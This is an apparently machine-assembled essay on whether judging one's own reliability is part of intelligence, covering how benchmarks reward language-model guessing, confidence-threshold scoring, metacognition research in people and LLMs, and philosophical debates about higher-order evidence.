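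"Why Language Models Hallucinate" found that nine of ten influential benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, and its instructions could lead a grader to give "I don't know" fewer points than a fair answer with factual errors.

Two real models, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, behave much like A and B. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a revised version of the work published in Nature, the same researchers gave them 4,326 short factual questions.

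| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When the researchers told both models that only right answers counted and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. So the original ranking partly reflected how willing each model was to guess. This should worry people who think that intelligence is getting answers right, because a test without instructions on how to treat uncertainty doesn't cleanly measure even that.

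The two-model argument shows that guessing raises scores under right-or-wrong grading. It does not show how much of the problem this grading causes, because developers also have reasons to reduce false statements, such as customer complaints. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, so they were well placed to see how developers use benchmarks, but they also had an interest in an explanation that puts part of the blame on other people's tests.

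### A stated confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model, in the question itself, how sure it should be before answering. If the threshold is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose answer has a probability *c* of being right expects

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points for giving it, and this is more than 0 only if *c* is greater than *t*.

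| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary marking) | 0 |
| 20% (the quarter-mark penalty) | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

Some exams for people already work this way and tell candidates the rule. The researchers mention several Indian entrance exams, the American Mathematics Competitions and earlier versions of the SAT. The thresholds are low, though. In NEET, the entrance exam for Indian medical schools, a right answer earns 4 marks and a wrong one loses 1. With four options per question, even a blind guess gains a quarter of a mark on average.

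The threshold also helps to explain why the Brier score penalized overconfidence so lightly. Suppose the solver, who is right 80% of the time but 90% confident, takes tests with different thresholds. At 50% or 75%, she and a well-calibrated version of herself would both answer every question, and at 95% neither would answer any. Her overconfidence matters only when the threshold is between 80% and 90%. At 85%, for example, a wrong answer is penalized 5.67 points, so she loses a third of a point per question on average by answering. The Brier score is in effect an average over all possible thresholds, weighted equally, and at most of them her mistake makes no difference. The same mistake could matter a great deal for a surgeon who should operate only if she is at least 85% sure of a diagnosis.

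Marking with a hidden penalty is an old idea. The new proposal is to state the penalty, and to do so in the benchmarks that developers already care about. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model may do best at one penalty and a bold one at another. If the model is told the confidence threshold that the penalty implies, the best policy is always to answer when its chance of being right is above the threshold and otherwise to decline. An examiner can then test a model's self-assessment by changing the threshold and watching when it declines, without asking it to state its confidence as a number. The researchers call this behavioural calibration.

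In the Nature version, the researchers tested the idea on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple way to reduce false statements, in which the model answers twice and says "I don't know" if its answers disagree. Under ordinary marking, with no rule stated, this method lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1 point, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. The method helped all four models at every stated penalty, including zero, where the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of declining.

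With one exception, models declined to answer more often as the threshold rose, but not nearly often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the double-checking method, so they would have done better by saying "I don't know" to every question. They were overconfident on these questions in the same way the solver was.

Kalai and colleagues accept that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a chatbot something. A patient who asks about a drug interaction expects the chatbot to realise that a wrong answer would be serious. A test with a stated threshold shows whether a model can act on its confidence when it is told the stakes, but not whether it can work them out itself, which is closer to practical judgement.

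### Whether evaluations have changed

Major evaluations have changed somewhat since September 2025, though some already asked about confidence before then. Models taking Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, are scored on calibration error as well as accuracy, and most had an error above 70% in mid-2025. But calibration error is a poor guide to how often a model makes things up. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that got every question wrong and stated 0% confidence each time would have a calibration error of zero. A model that got everything right but stated 0% confidence would have the highest possible error.

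In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis released a benchmark that deducts marks for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) cites the argument about rewarding guesses as a reason for this design. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), all but three of the models tested at launch were more likely to answer a hard question falsely than correctly. VentureBeat later reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with a net score of only 13. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version from October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67.

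Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, so a net score of 67 means it gets about 12% wrong and declines, or only partly answers, the other 9%. When it doesn't answer correctly, it is still more likely to give a wrong answer than to decline. The hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis defines it, is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest, at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest, at 8%. A model can keep this rate down by declining almost everything, so a low rate can be as easy to achieve as the ignoramus's calibration.

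Artificial Analysis also counts the benchmark towards its Intelligence Index, a widely used overall ranking. In an earlier version of the index, accuracy on the benchmark and the hallucination rate each had a weight of 6.25%. Version 5 raised the weight for accuracy to 10% and lowered the weight for avoiding hallucination to 5%, so admitting ignorance now counts for slightly less. Several of the index's other components, including tests of coding and science, are still pass or fail.

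The way the index combines the two figures is not a proper score either. It can slightly lower a model's total for knowing more, which a score shouldn't do. Suppose a model gets 79 questions out of a hundred right and 12 wrong, and declines 9. It earns 7.9 points for accuracy and 5 × 9/21 = 2.14 for avoiding hallucination, a total of 10.04. If it then learns the answer to one of the questions it declined, it earns 8 points and 5 × 8/20 = 2 points, and its total falls to 10.

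So evaluators have adopted the penalty for wrong answers more readily than the rest of the proposal. Much of the change has come through a separate test of false statements. Kalai and colleagues thought such a test would not be enough, although this one does affect an overall ranking. A year after Kalai and colleagues' paper, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, still describe the dominant way of evaluating models as centred on correctness.

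Şenol and colleagues gave 14 models 3,000 questions that the models should not have been able to answer reliably. The questions concerned invented people or things, events after the models' training, very obscure facts, or details missing from a supplied document. The researchers recorded how often each model declined or hedged, and how well its stated confidence matched its accuracy when it gave a definite answer. Models that did well on one measure did not reliably do well on the other. Fourteen models are too few to rule out a link, but the result suggests that stating confidence accurately and recognizing when not to answer may be different skills.

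## Whether judging one's own answers is a separate ability

Scoring well on a measure like the Brier score takes both knowledge and good judgment about how much to trust that knowledge. These may be a single ability, because someone who knows a subject well can use the same knowledge to answer a question and to check the answer. To find out, psychologists have to measure judging separately from answering. They give people a long series of questions, ask them to rate their confidence after each answer, and compare the ratings for right answers with those for wrong ones.

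### Sensitivity and bias

Confidence ratings can be bad in two ways. They may be too high or too low in general, which psychologists call bias. Or they may be no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which means the person has no metacognitive sensitivity. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes someone who says he is 100% sure whenever he is right and 99% sure whenever he is wrong. His sensitivity is perfect, because anyone who knew his habits could pick out every mistake, but he is far too confident when he is wrong. The overconfident solver, who says 90% every time, is only ten points too confident, but her ratings give no clue to which twenty answers are wrong.

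To measure sensitivity, researchers often calculate the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. The AUC is 1 for the man who says 99% when he is wrong. It is 0.5 for the solver, which is what she would get on average if she rated her answers by tossing a coin.

The AUC is a flawed measure because it depends on how good someone is at the task. Suppose a person answers a yes-or-no question by following her evidence, and feels more confident the further it leans one way. She makes a mistake when the evidence leans the wrong way. If her evidence is usually strong, it seldom leans far in the wrong direction, so she feels unsure about most of her mistakes. If it is usually weak, she feels unsure about her right answers too, so they are harder to tell from her mistakes.

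If the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve, as is usually assumed, someone who gets 80% of answers right and makes full use of her evidence when she rates her confidence will have an AUC of about 0.76. Someone who gets 60% right and uses her evidence equally well will have an AUC of about 0.58. The first looks like a better judge of her own answers, although both are judging as well as anyone could with the evidence they have.

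### Correcting for skill with meta-d′

The psychologists Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed a correction in 2012. It starts from a standard measure of how strong the evidence behind a person's answers is, written *d*′. Suppose a woman says yes to 80% of the questions whose answer is yes, and to 20% of those whose answer is no. Then

*d*′ = z(0.80) − z(0.20) = 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of the bell curve, in standard deviations. Pure guessing gives a *d*′ of 0.

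The next step is to set aside how many answers she got right and compare her confidence ratings on the right and wrong ones. Meta-*d*′ is the *d*′ that someone who made full use of her evidence would need to produce those ratings. Suppose the woman answers a hundred questions, gets eighty right, and rates each answer "sure" or "unsure". If she makes full use of her evidence and says "sure" 47 times, about 44 of those answers will be right and 3 wrong. If instead 41 are right and 6 wrong, her ratings match those of someone who makes full use of much weaker evidence, and her meta-*d*′ is only about 0.9.

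Dividing meta-*d*′ by *d*′ gives her metacognitive efficiency, which here is about 0.5. A person with an efficiency of 1 has used all the evidence behind her answers to judge them. Efficiency can go above 1 if she remembers something useful just after answering.

The correction works best for questions with two possible answers. Servajean and Servajean also note that researchers have recently challenged the belief that efficiency is wholly independent of skill and bias.

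### Good reasoners as judges of their own answers

If judging one's answers were the same ability as finding them, people who solve more problems should also judge their answers more efficiently. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues tested this in *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022) with 151 students and graduates, most from the University of Edinburgh. Each person answered 90 pattern puzzles like those in intelligence tests, choosing between two options for the missing piece, and rated each answer from 1 (very uncertain) to 4 (very certain).

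The better solvers were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones (meta-*d*′ correlated with *d*′ at .66). But efficiency hardly correlated with *d*′ (−.13, which could easily be chance), so the better solvers had better evidence to judge by but made no better use of it. This is good evidence that the two abilities differ, though it may slightly exaggerate the difference. Efficiency has *d*′ as its denominator, so any error that makes *d*′ too high makes efficiency too low, which could hide a weak positive correlation.

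In *Metacognitive Ability and the Precision of Confidence*, Somatori and Kunisato (2022) gave 78 Japanese students four-option questions on general knowledge and picture recognition, and asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after every answer. They estimated each student's chance of getting each question right from the student's overall ability and the question's difficulty. They then devised a measure of how closely a student's ratings followed those chances, after allowing for any general tendency to rate too high or too low.

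This measure was almost unrelated to the proportion of right answers (*r* = −.06 for general knowledge and .15 for pictures), but students who scored well on it in one task tended to do so in the other (*r* = .40). That is what we would expect of a separate ability that people carry from one subject to another. A second experiment, with 58 students and two different tasks, gave similar results: the correlations between metacognitive ability and accuracy were −.03 and .06, and the correlation between metacognitive ability in the two tasks was .37.

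However, there is a serious objection to the measure. Suppose a student happens to know the answer to a very hard question and says she is 100% sure. If her estimated chance of answering correctly was 30%, her score for metacognitive ability falls even though she was right. A student who reports middling confidence on every question may score higher. The correlation between tasks could therefore partly reflect how people use a rating scale.

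Somatori and Kunisato also calculated the standard efficiency ratio for the 58 students. The ratio correlated with accuracy at −.40 in one task and .30 in the other, and its correlation between the tasks was lower, at .13, which could be due to chance. They take this as a point in favour of their own measure. But the results establish only that the same students, answering the same questions, show a general ability to judge themselves on one measure and little sign of it on the other.

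### Confidence on intelligence tests

A larger study measured how high people's confidence is, not how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Confidence—More a Personality or Ability Trait?*, Burns, Burns and Ward (2016) gave 244 Australians two reasoning tests and a vocabulary test, and asked them to rate their confidence after each question. The participants also filled in questionnaires about their personality and general self-confidence.

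Questionnaire confidence and confidence in particular answers were largely unrelated (*r* = .28). The first correlated with emotional stability and extraversion, and the second with test scores. But a statistical model with separate factors for ability and confidence in answers fitted the data better than one with a single factor for both. People who were more confident than most on one test tended to be more confident on the others, beyond what their scores would explain.

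People's confidence also doesn't always match their ability. One study included 153 young adults (average age 20) and 91 older people (average age 73). On a set of pattern puzzles, the young adults got 57% right and the older people 40%, yet both groups were about 62% confident on average. On vocabulary, the older people did better than the young adults and were only five points too confident. The older people may not have noticed that the reasoning needed for the puzzles had become harder for them, or they may never have done such puzzles and had nothing to compare their answers with.

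These results don't show whether intelligent people are better calibrated. Burns and colleagues left individual calibration scores out of their correlational analysis because such scores are not very reliable. In one earlier study they cite, people's scores correlated at only .53 to .59 when measured two weeks apart. Unreliable scores would make any real link between intelligence and calibration look weaker than it is.

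### The Dunning–Kruger effect

Many people believe that the least able are also the least aware of their limits. In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that students in the bottom quarter on a test of logical reasoning scored around the 12th percentile, better than about 12% of the group, but on average estimated that they were at the 68th. The best students slightly underestimated their rank.

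Kruger and Dunning's explanation was that people need the same skills to do a task and to judge how well they did it. Recognizing an ungrammatical sentence, for example, takes much the same knowledge as writing a grammatical one. Unskilled people therefore carry a "dual burden" of doing badly and lacking the knowledge to realize it. If this is right, self-assessment is not a separate ability.

Statistical critics object, first, that a test score is partly luck. Some people land in the bottom quarter because they had a bad day, so their estimate of their usual rank looks inflated. The second objection is that the pattern would appear even if nobody had any idea of their rank. Suppose everyone guesses the 60th percentile, because most people think they are a little above average. The bottom quarter, whose true average is about the 12th percentile, will overestimate by 48 points, and the top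 quarter will underestimate by 28, even though neither group is better at judging its rank.

McIntosh and colleagues designed their study to test the dual-burden explanation. They measured skill with a separate set of 48 puzzles, so that luck on the main set could not produce the effect, and at the end they asked everyone to estimate their rank and score. As usual, less skilled people overestimated themselves more. Skill correlated at −.57 with overestimation of rank and at −.43 with overestimation of score.

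The researchers then used a statistical model to split the first of these relationships, estimated at −.54, into two parts. Differences in people's puzzle scores accounted for −.69. Differences in sensitivity, efficiency and bias accounted for +.15, so they slightly weakened the pattern instead of causing it. The poor solvers were also not unusually confident. Their average rating was about 2.3 out of 4, well below the good solvers' average and about the same as the good solvers' rating of their own wrong answers.

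So the dual-burden explanation fails for these puzzles. A more modest claim still holds, that unskilled people are worse at telling which of their answers are right because they have less to go on. The researchers also allow for an exception when someone confidently follows a mistaken rule. For example, the slave boy in *Meno* was sure that doubling the sides of a square would double its area, and he couldn't see his mistake without the geometry he lacked.

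### Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, unlike in a laboratory puzzle, nobody knows the answers until later. Starting in 2011, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which teams put probabilities on world events, such as whether a certain leader would still be in office on a certain date. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock helped lead the winning team.

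In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events over two years, using the Brier score to measure accuracy. People who did better on pattern puzzles were more accurate, but the correlation was only about .23. Open-mindedness, measured by a questionnaire about such things as willingness to consider evidence against one's beliefs, had a correlation with accuracy of about .10. How often people revised their forecasts predicted accuracy much better, with a correlation of about .49.

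Since the forecasters were above average in intelligence, the link with reasoning ability is probably stronger in the population as a whole. But a Brier score reflects both what a forecaster knows and how well she judges what she knows, so these correlations can't show which of the two intelligence helps with. The finding about revisions suggests that a habit of rechecking one's answers matters more than raw ability. Part of that finding may be explained by keen people both revising and reading more, and by forecasts made a week before an event benefiting from news that was not available three months earlier.

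### Judging work done with AI

People increasingly have to judge answers that are not entirely their own. The central evidence in Koch's *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) is *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, an experimental paper by Fernandes, Villa and colleagues in *Computers in Human Behavior*. In its two studies, 246 and 452 people worked on logical reasoning problems like those in the American law school admission test. In the first study, participants with help from a language model scored about 3 points above a baseline for the test but overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

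The usual Dunning–Kruger pattern shrank or vanished when people had a chatbot's help. The statistical account attributes the pattern mostly to differences between people's scores, which would shrink if a chatbot brought everybody's answers closer together. In *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an article from the Finnish research institute HIIT, Daniela da Silva Fernandes concludes from the results that current AI tools do not encourage people to reflect or to learn from their mistakes.

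Later evidence makes it doubtful that AI generally harms self-assessment. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment with 704 people in five groups, one of which had no AI. On a final test of six questions, people in every group underestimated their scores. The average underestimate was 0.93 of a question without AI and 0.53 with an ordinary AI assistant, a difference that could be due to chance. The AUC was 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with the assistant, which is also not a clear difference. However, six questions are too few to measure one person's sensitivity well, and the researchers had to exclude more than 300 people from the AUC comparison because they got every question right or every question wrong.

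### Whether a language model's confidence is about itself

A student can seem to know her own limits just by noticing which questions are hard. She says "unsure" on those, and that judgment is mostly right, but a stranger could have made it by looking at the exam paper. It is difficult to measure how much of people's self-assessment works this way. It is easier with language models, because researchers can ask many models the same thousand questions and check whether each model's confidence predicts its own results better than it predicts the other models' results.

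*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) tested 20 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six sets of questions covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. Before answering each question, the model had to say yes or no to whether it could solve it. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes.

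To test whether a model's confidence reflects its own ability, the researchers looked at questions that one model said it could answer and another said it couldn't. If confidence does reflect ability, the first model should do better on those questions. They measured the relation between confidence and success on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation, and got 0.04 for general knowledge and 0.03 for one set of mathematics problems. The link disappeared when they compared only models of similar accuracy.

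The one exception was another set of mathematics problems, where the figure was 0.07 and did not disappear. But the link came from pairs in which one model had been trained to reason step by step and the other had not. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it and reported the result. Moran and Whiting define self-knowledge as judging one's capabilities without using them, so they don't count this. Their definition seems too strict, since a pupil who tries the first line of a sum before saying whether she can do it is assessing herself sensibly.

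Another of their results is harder to explain away. For each set of questions, they asked one typical model for its judgement twenty times and compared the average with the combined judgements of all the models, each asked once. In nearly every case, the group predicted the model's results better than the model did. On mathematics, for example, GPT-4o's own judgement had an AUC of 0.63, and the group's had 0.74. Still, a single yes or no carries little information, and the models might show more self-knowledge if they gave percentages.

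Language models can be trained to predict their own accuracy. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, studied ten small open models, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Microsoft's phi-4. Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy (*r* = .04). After training, an estimate read from a model's internal state correlated with its accuracy at .73 on topics that had not come up in training.

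But what the models had learned depended on the subject. On arithmetic, the confidence of Qwen3.5-9B followed its accuracy almost perfectly (.99). On medical questions, its confidence followed accuracy less closely (.81) than it followed how consistently the model would pick the same option if asked again (.94). Consistency depends on the model as well as the question, so this is a kind of self-knowledge. It doesn't help when a model has firmly learned something false, because the model will confidently give the same wrong answer every time. In general, the models' confidence tracked accuracy on questions similar to those in training, and consistency on other questions.

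Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) show in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* that self-assessment can improve while accuracy stays about the same. They asked models trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answers. They then tested many slightly altered copies of each open model and moved the model towards the copies that did best at both tasks. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, answered 43% of the questions correctly before this training and 42% after. Its sensitivity, which measures how well it could tell what it knew from what it didn't, rose from 0.20 to 0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is moderate.

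| Model | Right answers | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B before training | 43% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B after training | 42% | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 0.68 |

A small model that got most questions wrong had become about as good as GPT-5.2 at judging which questions it could answer. Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, judged that it could answer 96% of the questions. Its judgements were correct on 91% of questions, more than any other model's, because it could in fact answer most of them. Unlike meta-*d*′, these figures are not corrected for skill, but this hardly matters for the small model, whose skill did not change.

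### Different measures, different rankings

The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between models. Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three tasks, each with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and had them rate their confidence. The models' efficiency ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so their ratings used much of the evidence behind their answers but not all of it. DeepSeek, judging whether phrases were positive or negative, had a higher AUC but a lower efficiency than Mistral, judging speech and writing. DeepSeek's task was easier, which raised its AUC.

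In an extreme case from *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score of eight models on one test of confidence, 88 out of 100, and the worst on another, 41. On the second test, it rated its confidence at 100% for eleven of twelve answers and 95% for the other. The scoring rules deducted points for such uniform ratings, and one answer was marked wrong because it included a physicist's middle initial. Twelve questions are also far too few to rank models. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a review of the wider research, found mixed results too. Some studies report that leading models judge their predictions better than people do on particular tasks, but these studies often use fewer than fifty examples.

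Much of the disagreement about whether self-assessment is a separate ability comes from measuring different things. Sensitivity, or how well people tell their right answers from their wrong ones, depends heavily on skill, because people can't sort answers using knowledge they don't have. Efficiency, or how much of their knowledge they use in the sorting, seems to have little to do with how much they have, at least among students solving puzzles. A person's general level of confidence is partly a habit carried from one test to the next. Researchers using the same ratings from the same people will therefore tend to find that clever people judge their own answers better if they report raw sensitivity, but not if they report efficiency.

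## Whether knowing how far to trust oneself belongs in the concept

Among students solving puzzles, the ability to solve them and the ability to judge one's own answers efficiently seem to vary separately. Counting the second ability as part of intelligence could therefore change who ranks as more intelligent. Experiments alone can't settle whether to count it, because two people could accept every figure in the studies and still disagree about whether the better judge of her own answers is the more intelligent.

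### An argument for including it

The argument for including self-assessment starts from the idea that intelligence is useful almost everywhere:

1. Intelligence is the mental ability that lets someone succeed in many different situations.
2. In most situations, a person who has an answer can act on it, ask for help or information, or wait.
3. Which of these is best depends on how likely the answer is to be right.
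4. So two people with the same answers will succeed to different degrees if one is better at judging those answers.
5. So the better judge is more intelligent.

Step 1 is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. Someone who defines intelligence by test scores will reject it, so the rest of the argument won't persuade them. Steps 2 and 3 are hard to deny outside exams. For example, a plumber who isn't sure which valve feeds the boiler can turn one, call the previous owner, or wait until morning.

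To illustrate step 4, suppose the overconfident solver translates a contract of 100 clauses and gets 80 right. A lawyer will check and correct any clause for £15, and each uncaught mistake will cost the solver £100. She is 90% sure of every clause, so she expects an unchecked one to cost her £10 on average and never asks the lawyer. The table compares her with two other translators who produce the same first draft.

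| Translator | Clauses sent to the lawyer | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Is 90% sure of every clause | 0 | £2,000 |
| Is 80% sure of every clause | 100 | £1,500 |
| Is certain of sixty and knows she guessed the other forty, half of them correctly | 40 | £600 |

An opponent can accept these sums and still resist step 5, because many things help people succeed without being part of intelligence. Step 1 requires a mental ability, which excludes good health and family money but not courage or patience, since those are mental too. A better reply is that self-assessment, unlike courage, involves getting something right. Whether clause 37 contains a mistake is a question with a true answer and evidence that bears on it, just like the question of what the clause means.

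But knowledge also helps people get things right, and nobody becomes more intelligent by learning a bus timetable. The solver could save £500 by looking up her past results and taking ten points off her confidence, and a clerk could do that for her. So the opponent has a good point about this kind of calibration, which depends on a fact about herself that somebody else could tell her. The point is weaker against the third translator, because nobody can tell her in advance which forty clauses she will guess. She has to work that out each time. The argument therefore supports including metacognitive sensitivity more strongly than it supports including calibration.

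### Choosing which shots to take

The philosopher Ernest Sosa makes a similar distinction in his theory of knowledge. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Explanations*, a review of his book of that name, describes his example of Diana, an archer who is skilled both at hitting her target and at choosing her shots. In 3:16 AM's *The Virtue Epistemologist*, Sosa calls an attempt "apt" if it succeeds because of the agent's competence. If Diana hits a distant deer through skill, her shot is apt even if she was reckless to try it. It is "fully apt" only if her success also comes from judging well that she could make the shot.

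A hunter who lets an easy deer walk past chooses as badly as one who wastes an arrow on a hopeless shot, so choosing well isn't the same as being cautious. To choose well, Diana needs an accurate idea of what she can hit in this wind at this distance, and a companion with the same aim might lack it.

Sosa says that judging risk matters much less in competitive archery, because the archer has so little choice of shots. In *The Virtue Epistemologists. Interview with Ernest Sosa* (2016), he adds that some activities, such as doodling or drifting in a canoe on a calm lake, involve hardly any risk to judge. A candidate taking a structured test is like the competitive archer, because the examiner has chosen the questions. If there is no penalty for wrong answers, the candidate should answer every question. A test that penalises wrong answers but not blanks is a little more like a hunt, because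 the candidate has to judge which questions to attempt.

Sosa's subject is knowledge, not intelligence, and an opponent can accept all of this. He may say that hunting takes both archery and good choice of shots, and that a hunter who chooses badly is no worse an archer for it. The disagreement is then about whether "intelligence" means only a skill, as "archery" does, or also includes judgment about when to use it, as "hunting" does. People who built the concept from test scores have reason to prefer the first meaning, while the New Haven adults who listed acting within one's limits among the marks of an intelligent person seem to have had something more like the second in mind.

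### A pilot short of oxygen

The archer's choice matters because she might miss. In *Lucky to be rational*, Elga (2008) describes a pilot who has done some tricky calculations and is confident that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while leaving them feeling clear-headed. Elga argues that she should become much less confident about the fuel, even if the altitude has not affected her and her calculation was flawless.

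If she ignores the warning and flies on, she has reasoned badly about whether to rely on her calculation, but an examiner who saw only the calculation would give her full marks because the arithmetic is correct. That makes her a harder case for the right-answers view than the solver, who was overconfident but also made twenty mistakes.

In *Higher-Order Evidence*, Christensen (2010) gives the example of a man who solves a simple logic puzzle and then learns that his coffee contained a drug. The drug makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong almost every time, without their noticing. If the other 20% always get them right, he should think his answer has only about a one in five chance of being correct. A friend who knows about the drug but drank no coffee has no reason to doubt her own answer to the same puzzle. So he has to assess his own reliability, not the difficulty of the puzzle.

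Some philosophers deny that the pilot should change her mind about the fuel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives a version in which pilots at her altitude get such calculations right only half the time. One view is that she should stay sure she has enough fuel, because her dials and charts still support that conclusion, while doubting that they support it. Another is that she should dismiss the warning. The philosopher Sophie Horowitz objects that, on the first view, a pilot who stayed sure of her answer on ten such flights could count all ten as right and conclude that altitude doesn't affect her. That conclusion would be absurd, and relying on it to fly a plane full of passengers would be very irresponsible.

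Christensen, however, imagines a thinker who reasons perfectly but gets strong, misleading evidence that somebody has drugged her. He argues that she should take the evidence seriously, although this means giving up a correct belief. An opponent could object that self-assessment is therefore only a remedy for weak reasoning and not part of intelligence. But even a thinker who never makes mistakes can't simply assume that she never does, and real people and machines do make them. A better objection is that the pilot needs little insight to doubt herself, since anyone who can read an altimeter could warn her. Elga says advice to doubt oneself is hard to follow because it is difficult to distance oneself from reasoning that seems good. If the reckless pilot knows the risk and can't bring herself to act on it, she may lack discipline rather than intelligence.

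### Sufficient, necessary, or a matter of degree

The calibrated ignoramus judges his own answers accurately, but hardly anyone would call him intelligent. Accurate self-assessment is therefore not sufficient for intelligence, but it could still be part of the concept, because hardly any single ability is sufficient. Binet's girl with the excellent memory was severely backward, yet Hendrycks and colleagues include memory in general intelligence.

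A different counterexample applies to the claim that intelligence requires self-assessment. The solver gets eighty out of a hundred hard questions right, and it would be odd to say that she isn't intelligent at all. The weaker claim that finding hard answers takes some self-criticism is more plausible. A child who could never tell that an attempt had failed would not finish Binet's rectangle, and a mathematician who could never tell would not finish a proof. Defenders of the right-answers view can accept this, because anyone who gets the hard answers has already shown that much self-criticism.

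The case of the translators supports a claim about degree, that if two people have the same answers, the one who better judges how likely they are to be right is more intelligent. The ignoramus is no counterexample, because we have to compare him with someone who knows as little. Suppose his neighbour also guesses every answer but claims to be 90% sure each time. It doesn't seem odd to call the ignoramus the less stupid of the two.

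The claim about degree isn't enough to rank people whose answers differ. One candidate may get eighty answers right without knowing which ones, while another gets seventy-five right and can identify most of her mistakes. Their ranking depends on how much we decide self-assessment should count, as it does with the Brier and logarithmic scores.

### Abilities that vary separately

Opponents can also point out that metacognitive efficiency seems almost unrelated to skill. The two therefore look like different traits, and using one word for both will confuse people.

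But a whole can have parts that vary separately. A field's length and width can vary independently, yet both determine its area. Stanovich's comparison of rationality with driving skill makes the same point. Whether this reply works depends on which concept of intelligence we start with. An ability unrelated to other mental abilities has little place in *g*, so someone who means *g* by "intelligence" should leave efficiency out. Someone who means the ability to succeed in many situations has no such reason to exclude it, but must accept that two equally intelligent people may have quite different mixtures of abilities.

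The evidence also helps opponents less than it seems to. The third translator saves money because she can tell her right answers from her wrong ones, and in the study by McIntosh and colleagues that ability was closely related to skill, while only efficiency was not.

### Judging one's own judgement

If an intelligent person has to judge how reliable her answers are, that judgement is another answer that may be unreliable. She would then have to judge how well she judges, and so on without end. Ryle used a similar regress against the idea that a cook must consult a rule before she acts. Elga's pilot faces the same difficulty, because she must decide how far to trust her brain using that same brain, which may be short of oxygen. Elga sets the difficulty aside by assuming that hypoxia doesn't affect this part of the pilot's reasoning.

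The philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio makes a similar argument about rules, according to the encyclopedia's article. If evidence about our own failings can override the ordinary rules for forming beliefs, it should also be able to override any rule about when it may override them. Either this regress never ends, or there is some rule that nothing can override. If one rule can have that status, it is hard to see why the ordinary rules can't. She concludes that we should not let such evidence override them.

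Doubts about one's own confidence can often be combined into a single number. Suppose the solver thinks there is a 70% chance that she is a good judge of her answers, and that this answer is 80% likely to be right if she is and 60% likely if she isn't. Then she should be 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 60% = 74% sure. Further doubts may change the number, but she needs only one number to decide whether to ask the lawyer. Philosophers call the general principle Rational Reflection. It requires our confidence to equal the average of the levels of confidence that might be rational, weighted by how likely we think each is to be the rational one.

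The principle fails in some cases. In an example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, a woman looks at a clock with no marks and a minute hand that jumps from minute to minute. Suppose it is rational for her to be 50% sure of the hand's actual position and 25% sure of each minute next to it. The hand is at 20, so she should be 50% sure that it is at 20. But she knows that if it is really at 19 or 21, she should be only 25% sure of 20. The weighted average of the levels that might be rational is therefore 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 25% = 37.5%. If she lowers her confidence to match, she moves away from the rational 50%.

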